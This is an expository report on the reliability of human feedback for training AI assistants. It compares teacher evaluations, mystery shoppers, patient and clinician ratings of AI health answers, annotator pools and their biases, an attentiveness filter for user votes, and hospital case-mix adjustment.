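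After this training, differences in observers' general strictness accounted for 10% or less of the variation in scores for most guides. But observers still often disagreed about particular lessons, and the same teacher could do well in one lesson and badly in the next. As a result, one observer's score for one lesson had a reliability of only 0.14 to 0.37 as a measure of the teacher. With the Framework for Teaching, a guide for any subject, reliability rose from 0.37 for one observer to 0.67 for four observers who each watched a different lesson.

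A survey of one class had a reliability of 0.66, about the same as those four trained observers. Students know less about teaching than observers do, but they see the teacher all year, and the survey averages the views of 20 to 75 of them. The questions also matter. The survey, called Tripod, asked students about things they could see rather than whether they liked the teacher. For example, it asked whether they agreed that the teacher explains something another way when they don't understand it (MET project, *Asking Students about Teaching*).

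A reliable measure can still be wrong, so the researchers also looked at test-score gains, meaning how much better students did at the end of the year than similar students elsewhere. They used ratings from one of a teacher's classes to predict the gains in another, because an unusually unruly class could lower both the ratings and the gains. These are the correlations with gains on state maths tests:

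| Observers' scoring guide | Observers alone | Observers and students | Observers, students and the first class's test gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| CLASS | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| UTOP | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| MQI | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

All of these figures look low partly because test gains are noisy too. The reliability of the maths gains was 0.48, so even a perfect measure of a teacher's effect would correlate with them at only about 0.69.

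Adding the students' views roughly doubled the correlation for most guides. The table also gives a rough idea of how well students did by themselves. The researchers gave each source the same spread and the same weight, so the correlation for the pair is

r(both) = (r(observers) + r(students)) / √(2 + 2c)

where c is the correlation between the observers' scores and the students'. For the Framework for Teaching, r(both) is 0.26 and r(observers) is 0.13. If c is zero, r(students) comes to 0.24, and if observers and students agreed at all, it must be higher. The other three guides give between 0.23 and 0.27. Students alone therefore predicted test gains about as well as students and observers together. They added a good deal to the observers, who added little to them.

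Other results from the project agree with this estimate. When teachers were ranked by the Framework alone, students of the top quarter gained 2.6 more months of maths learning than students of the bottom quarter. Adding the survey raised the difference to 4.8 months. In the project's earlier results, the difference was 4.6 months with the survey alone, according to NCTQ's *How(EdReform)StuffWorks*. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) gives the weights that best predicted gains on state tests for each combination of two subjects and two age groups. Past test gains got most of the weight, but the student survey got more weight than the observers in all four combinations (5% to 25% for the survey, 2% to 9% for the observers).

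Observers are still needed. On a test of conceptual understanding in maths, adding the student survey to the Framework or to MQI hardly changed the difference between high-rated and low-rated teachers, although it helped with the other two guides. An observer can also tell a teacher what to change. A survey might show that students stay confused, while an observer can see how the teacher tries to clear up the confusion and why it fails.

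Combining the sources also involved a trade-off. In middle-school English, the weights that best predicted gains on the state test gave a correlation of 0.69 with those gains, compared with 0.53 for equal weights. But equal weights made teachers' scores much steadier from year to year (a reliability of 0.76 against 0.51) and slightly better at predicting gains on a harder reading test. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how much weight to give each reward signal.

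The project also found that, for the same number of observations, adding a second observer improved reliability more than having the first observer score another lesson. If the same is true of annotators, a company comparing two models would get more reliable results by spreading the work among many people than by giving a few people more conversations each.

These results call for caution because the teachers were volunteers and the scores had no consequences for them or the observers. The project later assigned classes to teachers at random and found that teachers with better combined scores did produce larger gains on average. However, many students did not stay with their assigned teachers, which a review from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) says prevents a conclusive answer. Student ratings may also change once they have consequences for teachers. Brookings' *Ask the Students*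 mentions college professors who grade generously to get better evaluations, and recommends watching for student surveys that stop agreeing with other measures. AI companies could similarly watch for users' ratings that stop agreeing with annotators' ratings.

Students also have an advantage over chatbot users. Twenty or more students judge the same teacher for months, while a chatbot user usually judges an answer that nobody else has received.

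### Customers and mystery shoppers

Mystery shoppers are closer to paid annotators than classroom observers are, because they imitate the user. *Do mystery shoppers really predict customer satisfaction and sales performance?* uses large-scale data from three service retail chains to test whether shoppers' scores show what real customers think, as managers often assume. The shoppers' assessments had no substantial correlation with customers' evaluations. Customers' satisfaction was related to sales, but the shoppers' assessments were not. The sales comparison favours customers, since they decide whether to buy, but that does not explain why the shoppers' assessments failed to match customers' evaluations.

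One explanation is that mystery shoppers and customers judge different things. According to *Similar but different*, published by Quirk's, a mystery shopper's form measures how well staff meet the company's own service standards. A sales assistant can greet every visitor as the manual requires and still recommend the wrong coat, and a mystery shopper who doesn't need a coat may not notice. AI annotators who work from written guidelines could miss a poor answer in the same way. Another possible explanation is chance. If each shop gets only a few visits, its score will be as unreliable as a teacher's score from one or two lessons.

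Mystery shoppers may still help explain why customers are unhappy. Ipsos' *Mystery Shopping De-Mystified* (2024) compares a customer survey with shoppers' notes for a restaurant chain with drive-throughs. In the survey, 32% of customers were not satisfied with cleanliness, and shoppers reported badly kept restrooms and rubbish outside. For taste and quality the figure was 23%, and shoppers reported main dishes at the wrong temperature. Ipsos sells mystery shopping. The comparison also does not prove that these faults caused the complaints, because shoppers might have found similar faults where customers were happy.

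Researchers train standardized patients, medicine's equivalent of mystery shoppers, to portray a particular case. Fiscella and colleagues discuss them alongside patients' ratings. Because every doctor can see the same case, differences between patients don't affect comparisons between doctors. But standardized patients aren't ill, so they can't say whether the advice helped.

### Clinicians and patients judging AI health answers

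In an early comparison of AI health advice, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had clinicians judge answers from a chatbot and from physicians to questions posted on a public forum. The clinicians could assess accuracy and tone, but they were not the people who needed the advice. Later studies added lay readers or patients. Most of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how good AI advice is now, but they show how clinicians' judgments compare with those of patients and lay readers.

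Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used 59 messages that patients had sent to their clinicians. Six clinicians scored the original replies and several AI versions for information quality and empathy. Thirty lay people then scored their satisfaction with the original replies and with the type of AI reply the six clinicians had rated best. On a five-point scale, the AI replies averaged 3.96 and the original replies 3.05.

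The lay raters could see that the AI replies contained more, since these averaged 1,471 characters against 254 for the clinicians' replies. Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones got higher scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' view of quality, because lay raters were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology replies while clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest. That evidence is thin because the satisfaction scores for the two specialties were 4.09 and 4.00, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

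Patients who have the condition themselves also liked longer AI answers. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses in Bariatric Patient Inquiries* covers 200 real questions about weight-loss surgery, which GPT-4o and two human experts answered. An independent expert checked the answers without knowing who had written them and corrected any that needed it. Then 189 bariatric patients rated them. The AI's answers scored slightly higher for clarity (4.8 against 4.6) and much higher for completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2). About 65% of the patients preferred the AI's answers and 19% the physicians'. Because the expert had already checked the answers, they probably contained few mistakes by the time patients saw them, so the study doesn't show whether patients would have caught the mistakes themselves.

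Patients' ratings can also depend on who they think wrote the answer. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people, who preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points out of 5. But when the survey named the author, they were less satisfied with a reply from an AI than with one from a human.

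Clinicians' ratings also vary. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time, and their agreement on this was almost perfect (alpha = 0.94). They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors (alpha = 0.49). The expert found errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers and the evaluator with intermediate experience in 33%. A company that collects only preference comparisons would therefore miss this kind of disagreement about facts.

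*MedBot vs RealDoc* reports the opposite result. Medical experts ranked GPT-4 above physicians for correctness, comprehensibility, relevance and empathy on questions about rare diseases. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used different questions, models and physicians' answers. The experts in the rare-disease study also judged manner separately from content. They rated a smaller model, BioMistral 7B, well below the physicians for correctness, but its empathy ratings did not differ significantly from the physicians'.

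Readers without medical training might not distinguish an empathetic answer from an accurate one. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that answers with higher empathy ratings sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Dangerous answers seem to have been uncommon, though. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers it covered, and that patients often appreciated the extra detail.

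Few of these raters were judging answers to questions they had asked. An exception is *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, in which urology patients put their own questions to GPT-4 and preferred it to search engines but not to urologists. This might mean that people are harder to please when the health problem is theirs, but the patients were also comparing GPT-4 with urologists in general, while Kim's lay raters compared it with written replies that were often only a sentence or two long.

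Clinicians are also end users when an AI drafts replies for them to send. They have the patient's record, which most outside raters lack, and they are responsible for what goes out. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial by Garcia and colleagues in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and some complained about tone, relevance and accuracy. Raters often score such drafts as highly as clinicians' own replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, yet in real-world pilots clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. The unused drafts were not necessarily bad, since a clinician who can answer in two lines may not want to read a twelve-line draft.

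## Who gives ratings, and how carefully

Researchers recruited most of the raters in these comparisons themselves and knew who they were. AI companies publish much less about the people whose ratings train their assistants. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers hire and prepare annotators, gives details about InstructGPT's contractors but reports finding no further information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. The best-documented pools are therefore several years old, and much of the newer information comes from leaked documents and interviews.

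### Documented pools

OpenAI described two of its early annotator pools, the InstructGPT contractors and the people in *WebGPT* (2021), who compared answers from a model that could search the web. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the crowdworkers whose feedback helped train an early Anthropic assistant. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to record how people from many countries rate AI answers, rather than to train a product. They paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to fill in a survey, chat with 21 models and score the replies.

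| Pool | Raters | Screening or quotas | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | A paid trial of a few hours, which researchers checked by hand | 74% with researchers, 73% with one another |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Agreement with researchers, replies to sensitive prompts, a self-assessment | 72.6% with one another |
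| Anthropic, 2022 | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus some from Upwork | Spot-checks of their writing | About 63% with researchers |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 people on Prolific, born in 75 countries | Quotas by country, and by age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US | None, as people rated their own conversations |

The number of annotators can overstate how many opinions a dataset contains. Five of the 56 WebGPT contractors supplied about half of the data. If those five split their half evenly and the other 51 split the rest evenly, personal quirks would average out only as well as in a pool of 18 people who did equal amounts of work (18 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares). At Anthropic, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers decided whom to keep.

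OpenAI and Anthropic also screened for different things. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank answers and flag sensitive text, and looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' own choices, which favours people who judge as the researchers do. They also asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about, because the law did not let OpenAI hire by demographic group. Anthropic's team chose people who wrote well, guessing that they would also judge well. These workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, since the workers were rating answers to their own prompts and knew what they had wanted. But they also often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking.

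Little is known about who the InstructGPT contractors were. Only 19 answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or no more than about four people of each nationality. Three-quarters were under 35 and about 90% had a degree.

To get a broad sample, Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US, matching each group to census figures, and ran 33 separate country studies so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The sample still leans White, Western and educated. Everyone in it speaks English, and the two census-matched groups make up 40% of it. Later projects that reuse the data, such as *PRISM-X* (2026), which studied personalised training, inherit this mix.

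*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset meant to bring more voices into training, and reports that models cannot learn certain preferences from feedback collected in the usual ways. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so a varied pool of raters probably needs varied answers too.

### Expert contractors in 2025 and 2026

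Mercor, which recruited some of OpenAI's contractors, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site. Another firm, Handshake AI, has used 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers on a project for OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. These freelancers earn at least $50 an hour to invent a persona and tasks that reflect real work in their occupations.

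The Chinese feature follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. An AI system interviewed her for Mercor, and she had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She and several hundred others wrote sample requests, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging an answer, and nobody told her whose model they were for. The project stopped two days after she started. Mercor then offered her work rating real chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. The briefing began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

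Katya's professional skill was in marketing copy, which gave her no special insight into whether a learner in Vietnam had understood a correction. So when an employer moves experts between projects, their ratings can be no better informed than those of any other third party.

Pay varies a lot. A journalist who rates anonymised chats against a scoring guide on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British trainer who earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work and nothing for 12 hours of training, which put him below the minimum wage. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 said they were paid fairly, though the survey came from their employer.

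### Haste, guidelines and chatbots

The Guardian report that Casilli reproduces describes a rater of Google's AI whose time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. She came to doubt the quality of her work. Reading 500 words takes only two or three minutes, so a shorter limit mostly cuts into the checking. Fifteen minutes may still be enough for some answers, as the WebGPT contractors averaged about ten minutes per comparison.

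Some paid raters hardly try. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a study in which crowdworkers judged whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 people, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers each classified 20 texts using instructions from published research. They agreed with other human coders less often than language models did. Both tasks are narrower than rating a chatbot's answer, but inattention is easier to measure when a task has something close to a right answer.

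Attentive raters can be inconsistent too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between the two. The same student gave the same verdict both times in 60% of cases and preferred a different answer each time in 12%. Agreement between students was nearly the same in both formats (a weighted kappa of 0.38 and 0.40), so a company that looked only at agreement between raters would not notice that the format had changed the labels.

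A careful annotator can also follow the guidelines without satisfying the person who asked. Under the guide for InstructGPT's final evaluation, annotators could rate a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes areas such as legal advice. The tenant's letter to the landlord would probably count as legal advice, in which case a contractor would have to favour the version with fewer doubtful claims, even if the tenant would have accepted a doubtful claim in exchange for a more forceful letter. That may be better for the tenant, but it is OpenAI's judgment rather than the tenant's.

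Some annotators use chatbots to do their work, even though they can be fired for it. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time". Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell a suspected colleague what raised the suspicion.

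Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers. The share who received such answers is probably higher, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed them. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use chatbots for writing tasks, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted doing so. Nine of the researchers surveyed said they had used AI to answer the survey.

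These figures are for writing tasks. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two letters is better submits only a click, which gives reviewers no writing style to inspect, so nobody knows how common this is. Project Lily's written critiques at least give reviewers something to read. On a task with clear rules, a chatbot's label may be better than a careless worker's. But a company that pays for human reactions and gets a chatbot's instead is training one model on another's judgments. Its agreement scores could also rise, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than the students did, while matching the students' preferences only moderately.

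Deliberate sabotage seems rarer. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. If 73% of honest raters prefer the courteous letter and one rater in 20 reverses every vote, its share falls only to about 71%. The damage would be much greater if a saboteur were one of the five people who supply half the data.

### Errors that a whole pool shares

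Working conditions can cause shared errors, which averaging does not remove. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for such errors. They define a rater's state as the person's mood, attention and emotional control while working. For example, raters who spend months reading distressing chats might come to prefer replies that comfort the user straight away over replies that move on to practical help. The paper calls a lasting change like this a rater state shift, and a rater state confound if it affects the recorded choices.

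Their model is simple. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would choose the comforting reply under normal conditions, f the fraction of ratings that come from strained raters, and δ the amount by which strain raises their chance of choosing it. The share in the data is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the share is 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this share gives a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, this is a factor of about 3.3.

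Agreement checks miss such errors because they compare raters with one another. Suppose 70% of rested raters would choose the letter that cites a real statute, while 70% of exhausted raters would choose the other letter because it is shorter. In both groups, two raters will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Testing the reward model on comparisons it has not seen does not help either if the same exhausted group made them.

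Shared conditions also make a pool less informative than its size suggests. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ measures how alike the ratings within a group are, the pool is worth only

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 48. Grouping raters makes an estimate less precise, whereas strain that pushes them all the same way makes it wrong, and it would do so even if the raters had never met.

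All of these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has directly measured ρ among people who rate AI answers, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. They say it would be weakened if ratings stayed stable both within a working session and over longer periods, after accounting for changes in topics, models and guidelines. Mostly, only the companies have the records to check this. Outsiders could run the proposed pilot, which measures the emotional style of three public versions of one model on 200 prompts, but it could not show that raters' strain had caused the style. A company could test for the problem more directly by having a second group of raters, working under different conditions, rate a sample of the same answers.

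### Users who rate and users who stay silent

No employer requires users to keep rating when they are tired, but most users may never leave a rating. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues studied an experimental Amazon chatbot that asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Only 307 of 760 users (40%) gave one. No comparable figure for today's chatbots appears to be public, but a thumbs-up button that users aren't asked to press probably gets fewer responses than a direct question.

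Users who gave scores differed from those who didn't. The chatbot had offered everyone a short story, and 70% accepted. Those who accepted were more likely to give a score later than those who declined (44% against 32%), and their average score was higher (3.63 against 3.00). Weighting the two groups by their true sizes lowers the overall average only from 3.48 to 3.44. The bigger worry is that users who gave no score may have liked the conversation less than similar users who did, which cannot be checked from the scores alone.

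The story also contained questions about personality, such as whether the listener would check on someone who looked sad. Among 195 users, more agreeable people gave higher scores, by about 0.3 points for each step on a scale from 0 to 2. Extraverted people also seemed to give higher scores, but this could be chance (p = 0.098). The two traits together explained only 4.5% of the variation in scores. That may be an underestimate, because the story measured agreeableness with just two questions. People who declined the story were never asked these questions, so the results don't cover them.

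Some users score generously, so a high score from one of them is weak evidence that an answer was good. Asking users to choose between two answers avoids this problem, since the same person judges both. But users can click either answer just to get back to their chat.

### Estimating how attentive each user is

Cai and Li try to identify careless raters from their voting records alone, without looking at the prompts or the answers.

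1. The platform shows each user two answers from different models, A and B, where A is better on average. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose A.
2. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and chooses A with probability 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2). With η = 1 the user chooses A as often as μ says, and with η = 0 the user is tossing a coin.
3. The algorithm starts with a guess about the whole population, for example that 80% of users are attentive (η = 0.98) and 20% are casual (η = 0.2).
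4. Using this guess, it calculates from each user's votes how likely that user is to be attentive. This is the expectation step.
5. It then updates the guess. The average of those probabilities becomes the new share of attentive users, and the two values of η change to fit the votes better. This is the maximisation step.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the numbers stop changing. The company then ranks the users by attentiveness and trains only on the votes of those near the top.

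Suppose μ is 0.74. Under the starting guess, attentive users choose A about 74% of the time and casual users about 55%. Someone who chose A in 37 of 50 comparisons then has a 99.5% chance of being attentive, while someone who chose A in 30 of 50 has a 38% chance. Ten votes provide much less evidence. A user who chose A five times out of ten still has a 55% chance of being attentive, so the method needs people who vote often.

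Cai and Li prove that, if μ is known and the same for everyone, the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and votes grow. They tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. In each comparison, the user followed a reward model's preference with probability η and otherwise chose at random. They then trained a language model by direct preference optimisation, once on all the votes and once on the votes of the most attentive 80% of users. In four settings, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points.

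The benefit depended on how different the two models were:

| μ | Win rate with all votes | Win rate with the filter | Win rate if true attentiveness were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, attentive users and users who choose at random both pick A half the time, so the filter can't tell them apart. Companies often compare versions that are nearly equal, so to use this method they would have to show some users an answer they expect to be worse.

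The company also needs to get μ from someone other than the users, because a user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or barely attentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. But with 50 labels, an estimate of 0.74 could easily be off by 0.12, and it would include any errors the experts share.

No version of the filter can correct attentive users who are wrong. In the simulation, an attentive vote is correct by definition, because it follows the reward model. But a real tenant can read both letters closely and still choose the one that cites a statute that doesn't exist. The filter can even favour poor judgment. A user who chose A all 50 times would get the highest attentiveness score, although with μ at 0.74 a perfect judge would have chosen B about 13 times.

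The filter removes hostile users who pick the worse answer on purpose, because they choose A less than half the time. But it also removes people with unusual needs. If the two models are equally good at legal questions, a lawyer who asks nothing else will look the same as someone who picks at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to handle such differences, but the company would then need a separate estimate of μ for each group.

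## Adjusting for who is in the rater pool: the hospital method

Average patient ratings are a fair way to compare doctors only if each doctor has a similar mix of generous and harsh patients, and the same is true of users' ratings of AI assistants. An assistant that mostly helps students with homework and one that mostly helps lawyers with contracts could give equally good answers and still get quite different ratings. The mix of people a provider serves is called its case mix, or patient mix. For almost twenty years, the US government has adjusted hospitals' ratings for case mix, and AI companies could borrow much, but not all, of the method.

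### Correcting a hospital's score

The hospital ratings come from HCAHPS, a survey of people who have recently left hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US government's health insurance for older Americans, oversees it. *The HCAHPS Survey* (CMS, 2024) describes it as the first national, standardised survey of patients' views of hospital care with public results. Many of its 32 questions ask how often something happened, with answers from "never" to "always". A hospital's main score on each topic is the percentage of patients who chose the most positive answer. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* (Elliott, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that HCAHPS decided 25% of the payments in one Medicare bonus scheme in 2022.

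Some patients rate the same care higher than others do. For example, older and less educated patients tend to be more positive than younger and better educated ones, according to Elliott's *The Rationale for Case-Mix and Mode Adjustments to AHRQ's CAHPS Surveys*. Without a correction, a hospital could raise its score by avoiding patients who tend to give low ratings.

CMS therefore estimates what each hospital would have scored with an average set of patients. CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) gives the formula:

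y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁)

- y is the hospital's score after a separate correction for how it ran the survey, such as by post or by phone.
- y′ is the score after the correction for patient mix.
- h₁ to h₂₁ are the hospital's averages on 21 patient variables, such as the share of patients who planned their stay.
- m₁ to m₂₁ are the national averages on the same variables.
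- a₁ to a₂₁ are the points to add for each unit by which the hospital's average exceeds the national one. They are negative for variables that go with warmer answers.

The variables cover age, education, self-rated overall health, self-rated mental health, the language spoken at home, whether the patient planned the stay, the service line (medical, surgical or maternity care, split by sex) and how late the patient replied. Some of these need several terms because, for example, each age band has its own. Two more terms let the effect of surgical and maternity care vary with age. These are some of the October 2026 values for communication with doctors:

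| Patient variable | Points to add | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated overall health, per level from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor) | +3.23 | 2.959 |
| Self-rated mental health, per level on the same scale | +4.22 | 2.342 |
| Education, per level from 1 (8th grade or less) to 6 (more than a four-year degree) | +1.86 | 3.773 |
| Planned stay | −6.96 | 20.35% |
| Spanish at home, compared with English | −3.55 | 4.52% |
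| Aged 18–24, compared with 85 and over | +3.76 | 1.67% |
| Aged 65–74, compared with 85 and over | −3.68 | 26.70% |
| Lateness of reply, per percentile | +0.19 | 13.93 |

Suppose a hospital scores 78% for communication with doctors. Its patients rate their own health half a level worse than the national average, so it gains 3.23 × 0.5, or about 1.6 points. Planned stays are ten percentage points more common there than nationally, so it loses 6.96 × 0.10, or about 0.7 points. If its patients are otherwise average, the adjusted score is 78.9%, which CMS would round to 79%.

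An adjustment of 0.9 points is smaller than the error that chance can cause. CMS recommends that hospitals collect at least 300 completed surveys a year, and a score of 78% from 300 patients has a standard error of about 2 points. But chance errors vary from year to year, and without the adjustment a hospital with unusually sick patients would lose points every year. Elliott says the correction is small for most hospitals but occasionally large for those with very atypical patients.

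### Where the adjustments come from

CMS has to estimate the points without confusing harsh patients with bad hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each. At the better one, 80% of healthy patients and 75% of sick patients choose "always". At the worse one, the figures are 70% and 65%, so being sick lowers the score by 5 points at both. But if the better hospital has 20 sick patients and the worse one has 80, then across both hospitals 67% of sick patients choose "always", compared with 78% of healthy ones. An adjustment based on that 11-point gap would be too large and would hide part of the real difference in care between the hospitals.

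CMS avoids this with a regression that gives every hospital its own baseline, so the estimates come only from differences between patients at the same hospital. It then reverses the sign of each estimate, so if being one level sicker lowers the score by 3.23 points, the adjustment adds 3.23. CMS repeats the regression with new data for each release, and it announced the values for January 2027 on 25 November (*What's New*, 2026).

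CMS's *Mode and Patient-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS® Hospital Survey (HCAHPS)* (2008) describes a search for patient traits that both predict ratings and vary meaningfully between hospitals. A trait that is equally common at every hospital needs no adjustment, even if it predicts ratings, because it can't make a comparison unfair.

The trait must also be beyond the hospital's control. Elliott gives the example of age, since a hospital can tailor its care to older patients but can't make them younger. Patients report better experiences where there are more staff, but CMS does not adjust for staffing, because a hospital that hires too few nurses should get a lower score. It does not adjust for length of stay for the same reason.

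Self-rated health is a borderline case for adjustment. Patients rate it after leaving the hospital, so bad treatment might lead them to report worse health, and the adjustment would then raise the hospital's score.

### Why the way of asking matters more

Hospitals can survey their patients by post, by phone or by a combination that may begin with an email. CMS calls this the survey mode. It measures the effect of mode through experiments that randomly assign patients at the same hospital to different modes. Comparing hospitals that chose different modes wouldn't isolate this effect, because better-funded hospitals, for example, might be more likely to use the phone.

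The first experiment covered 27,229 hospital stays at 45 hospitals in 2006. Patients who answered by phone were more positive than those who answered by post, and this difference varied little between hospitals. The latest experiment, in 2021, assigned 36,001 patients at 46 hospitals to six survey procedures. CMS used it to set the corrections that have applied since January 2025. A hospital that surveys by phone now loses 5.4 points for communication with nurses, 2.5 for communication with doctors and 7.2 for restfulness, compared with one that surveys by post.

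Elliott gives two reasons why answers change with the survey mode. People are more inclined to give a polite answer to a live interviewer than to a form. People who hear a list of options also tend to pick the last one, which on most HCAHPS questions is "always". He thinks the second reason may matter more, since reversing the order of the options can reverse the effect.

For a single patient, being one level worse in mental health shifts the doctor score by 4.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for being surveyed by phone. But the phone effect applies to every patient a phone-only hospital surveys, while most hospitals have a patient mix fairly close to the national average. To offset the 5.4 points it loses on communication with nurses by surveying by phone, a hospital would need patients about 1.6 levels sicker than average on a five-level scale.

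Hospitals' scores are also close together, so a few points can move a hospital a long way in the rankings. Elliott, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2009) found that some mode effects in the first experiment amounted to more than 30 percentile places, and that they were generally larger than the total effect of patient mix. Star ratings use a different scale, on which the phone correction for communication with nurses is 1.33 points. According to CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026), the bands for three and four stars on that measure are each only two points wide, so the correction can lower a hospital's rating by a star.

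The survey mode also changes who replies. In the 2021 experiment, Elliott and colleagues got replies from 24.3% of patients contacted by post alone, 22.1% of those contacted by phone alone and 36.5% of those contacted by email, then post, then phone. Compared with post alone, this sequence brought in 32% more completed surveys from White patients, 75% more from Black patients and 90% more from Hispanic patients.

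Most patients still didn't reply, and HCAHPS accounts for them only indirectly. Late repliers are less positive than early ones, so the formula adjusts a hospital's scores for how late its replies came in. It measures lateness by each reply's place in the order of arrival, as a percentage of all the patients the hospital tried to survey. If 40% of patients reply, the last reply is at the 40th percentile and the average reply is at about the 20th. That average is about 6 percentiles above the national average of 13.93, and at 0.19 points per percentile, the hospital gains about 1.2 points for communication with doctors. In effect, the adjustment offsets the lower ratings a hospital gets when it reaches reluctant patients.

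CMS also tested weighting the replies to represent patients who did not answer, and concluded in 2008 that this was unnecessary once it had adjusted for patient mix. But the weights could use only facts in the records, such as age, sex and emergency admission. If patients of the same age and sex did not answer because they disliked the hospital, neither correction would reveal it, and the Amazon chatbot's scores had the same limitation.

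### The same calculation for AI assistants

Suppose assistant A satisfies 90% of its casual users and 60% of its expert users, while assistant B satisfies 80% and 50%. A is better for both groups. But 80% of A's users are experts, who are harder to please, while 80% of B's users are casual.

| | Casual users satisfied | Expert users satisfied | Share of casual users | Raw score | Score with half casual, half expert |
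|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 66% | 75% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 50% | 80% | 74% | 65% |

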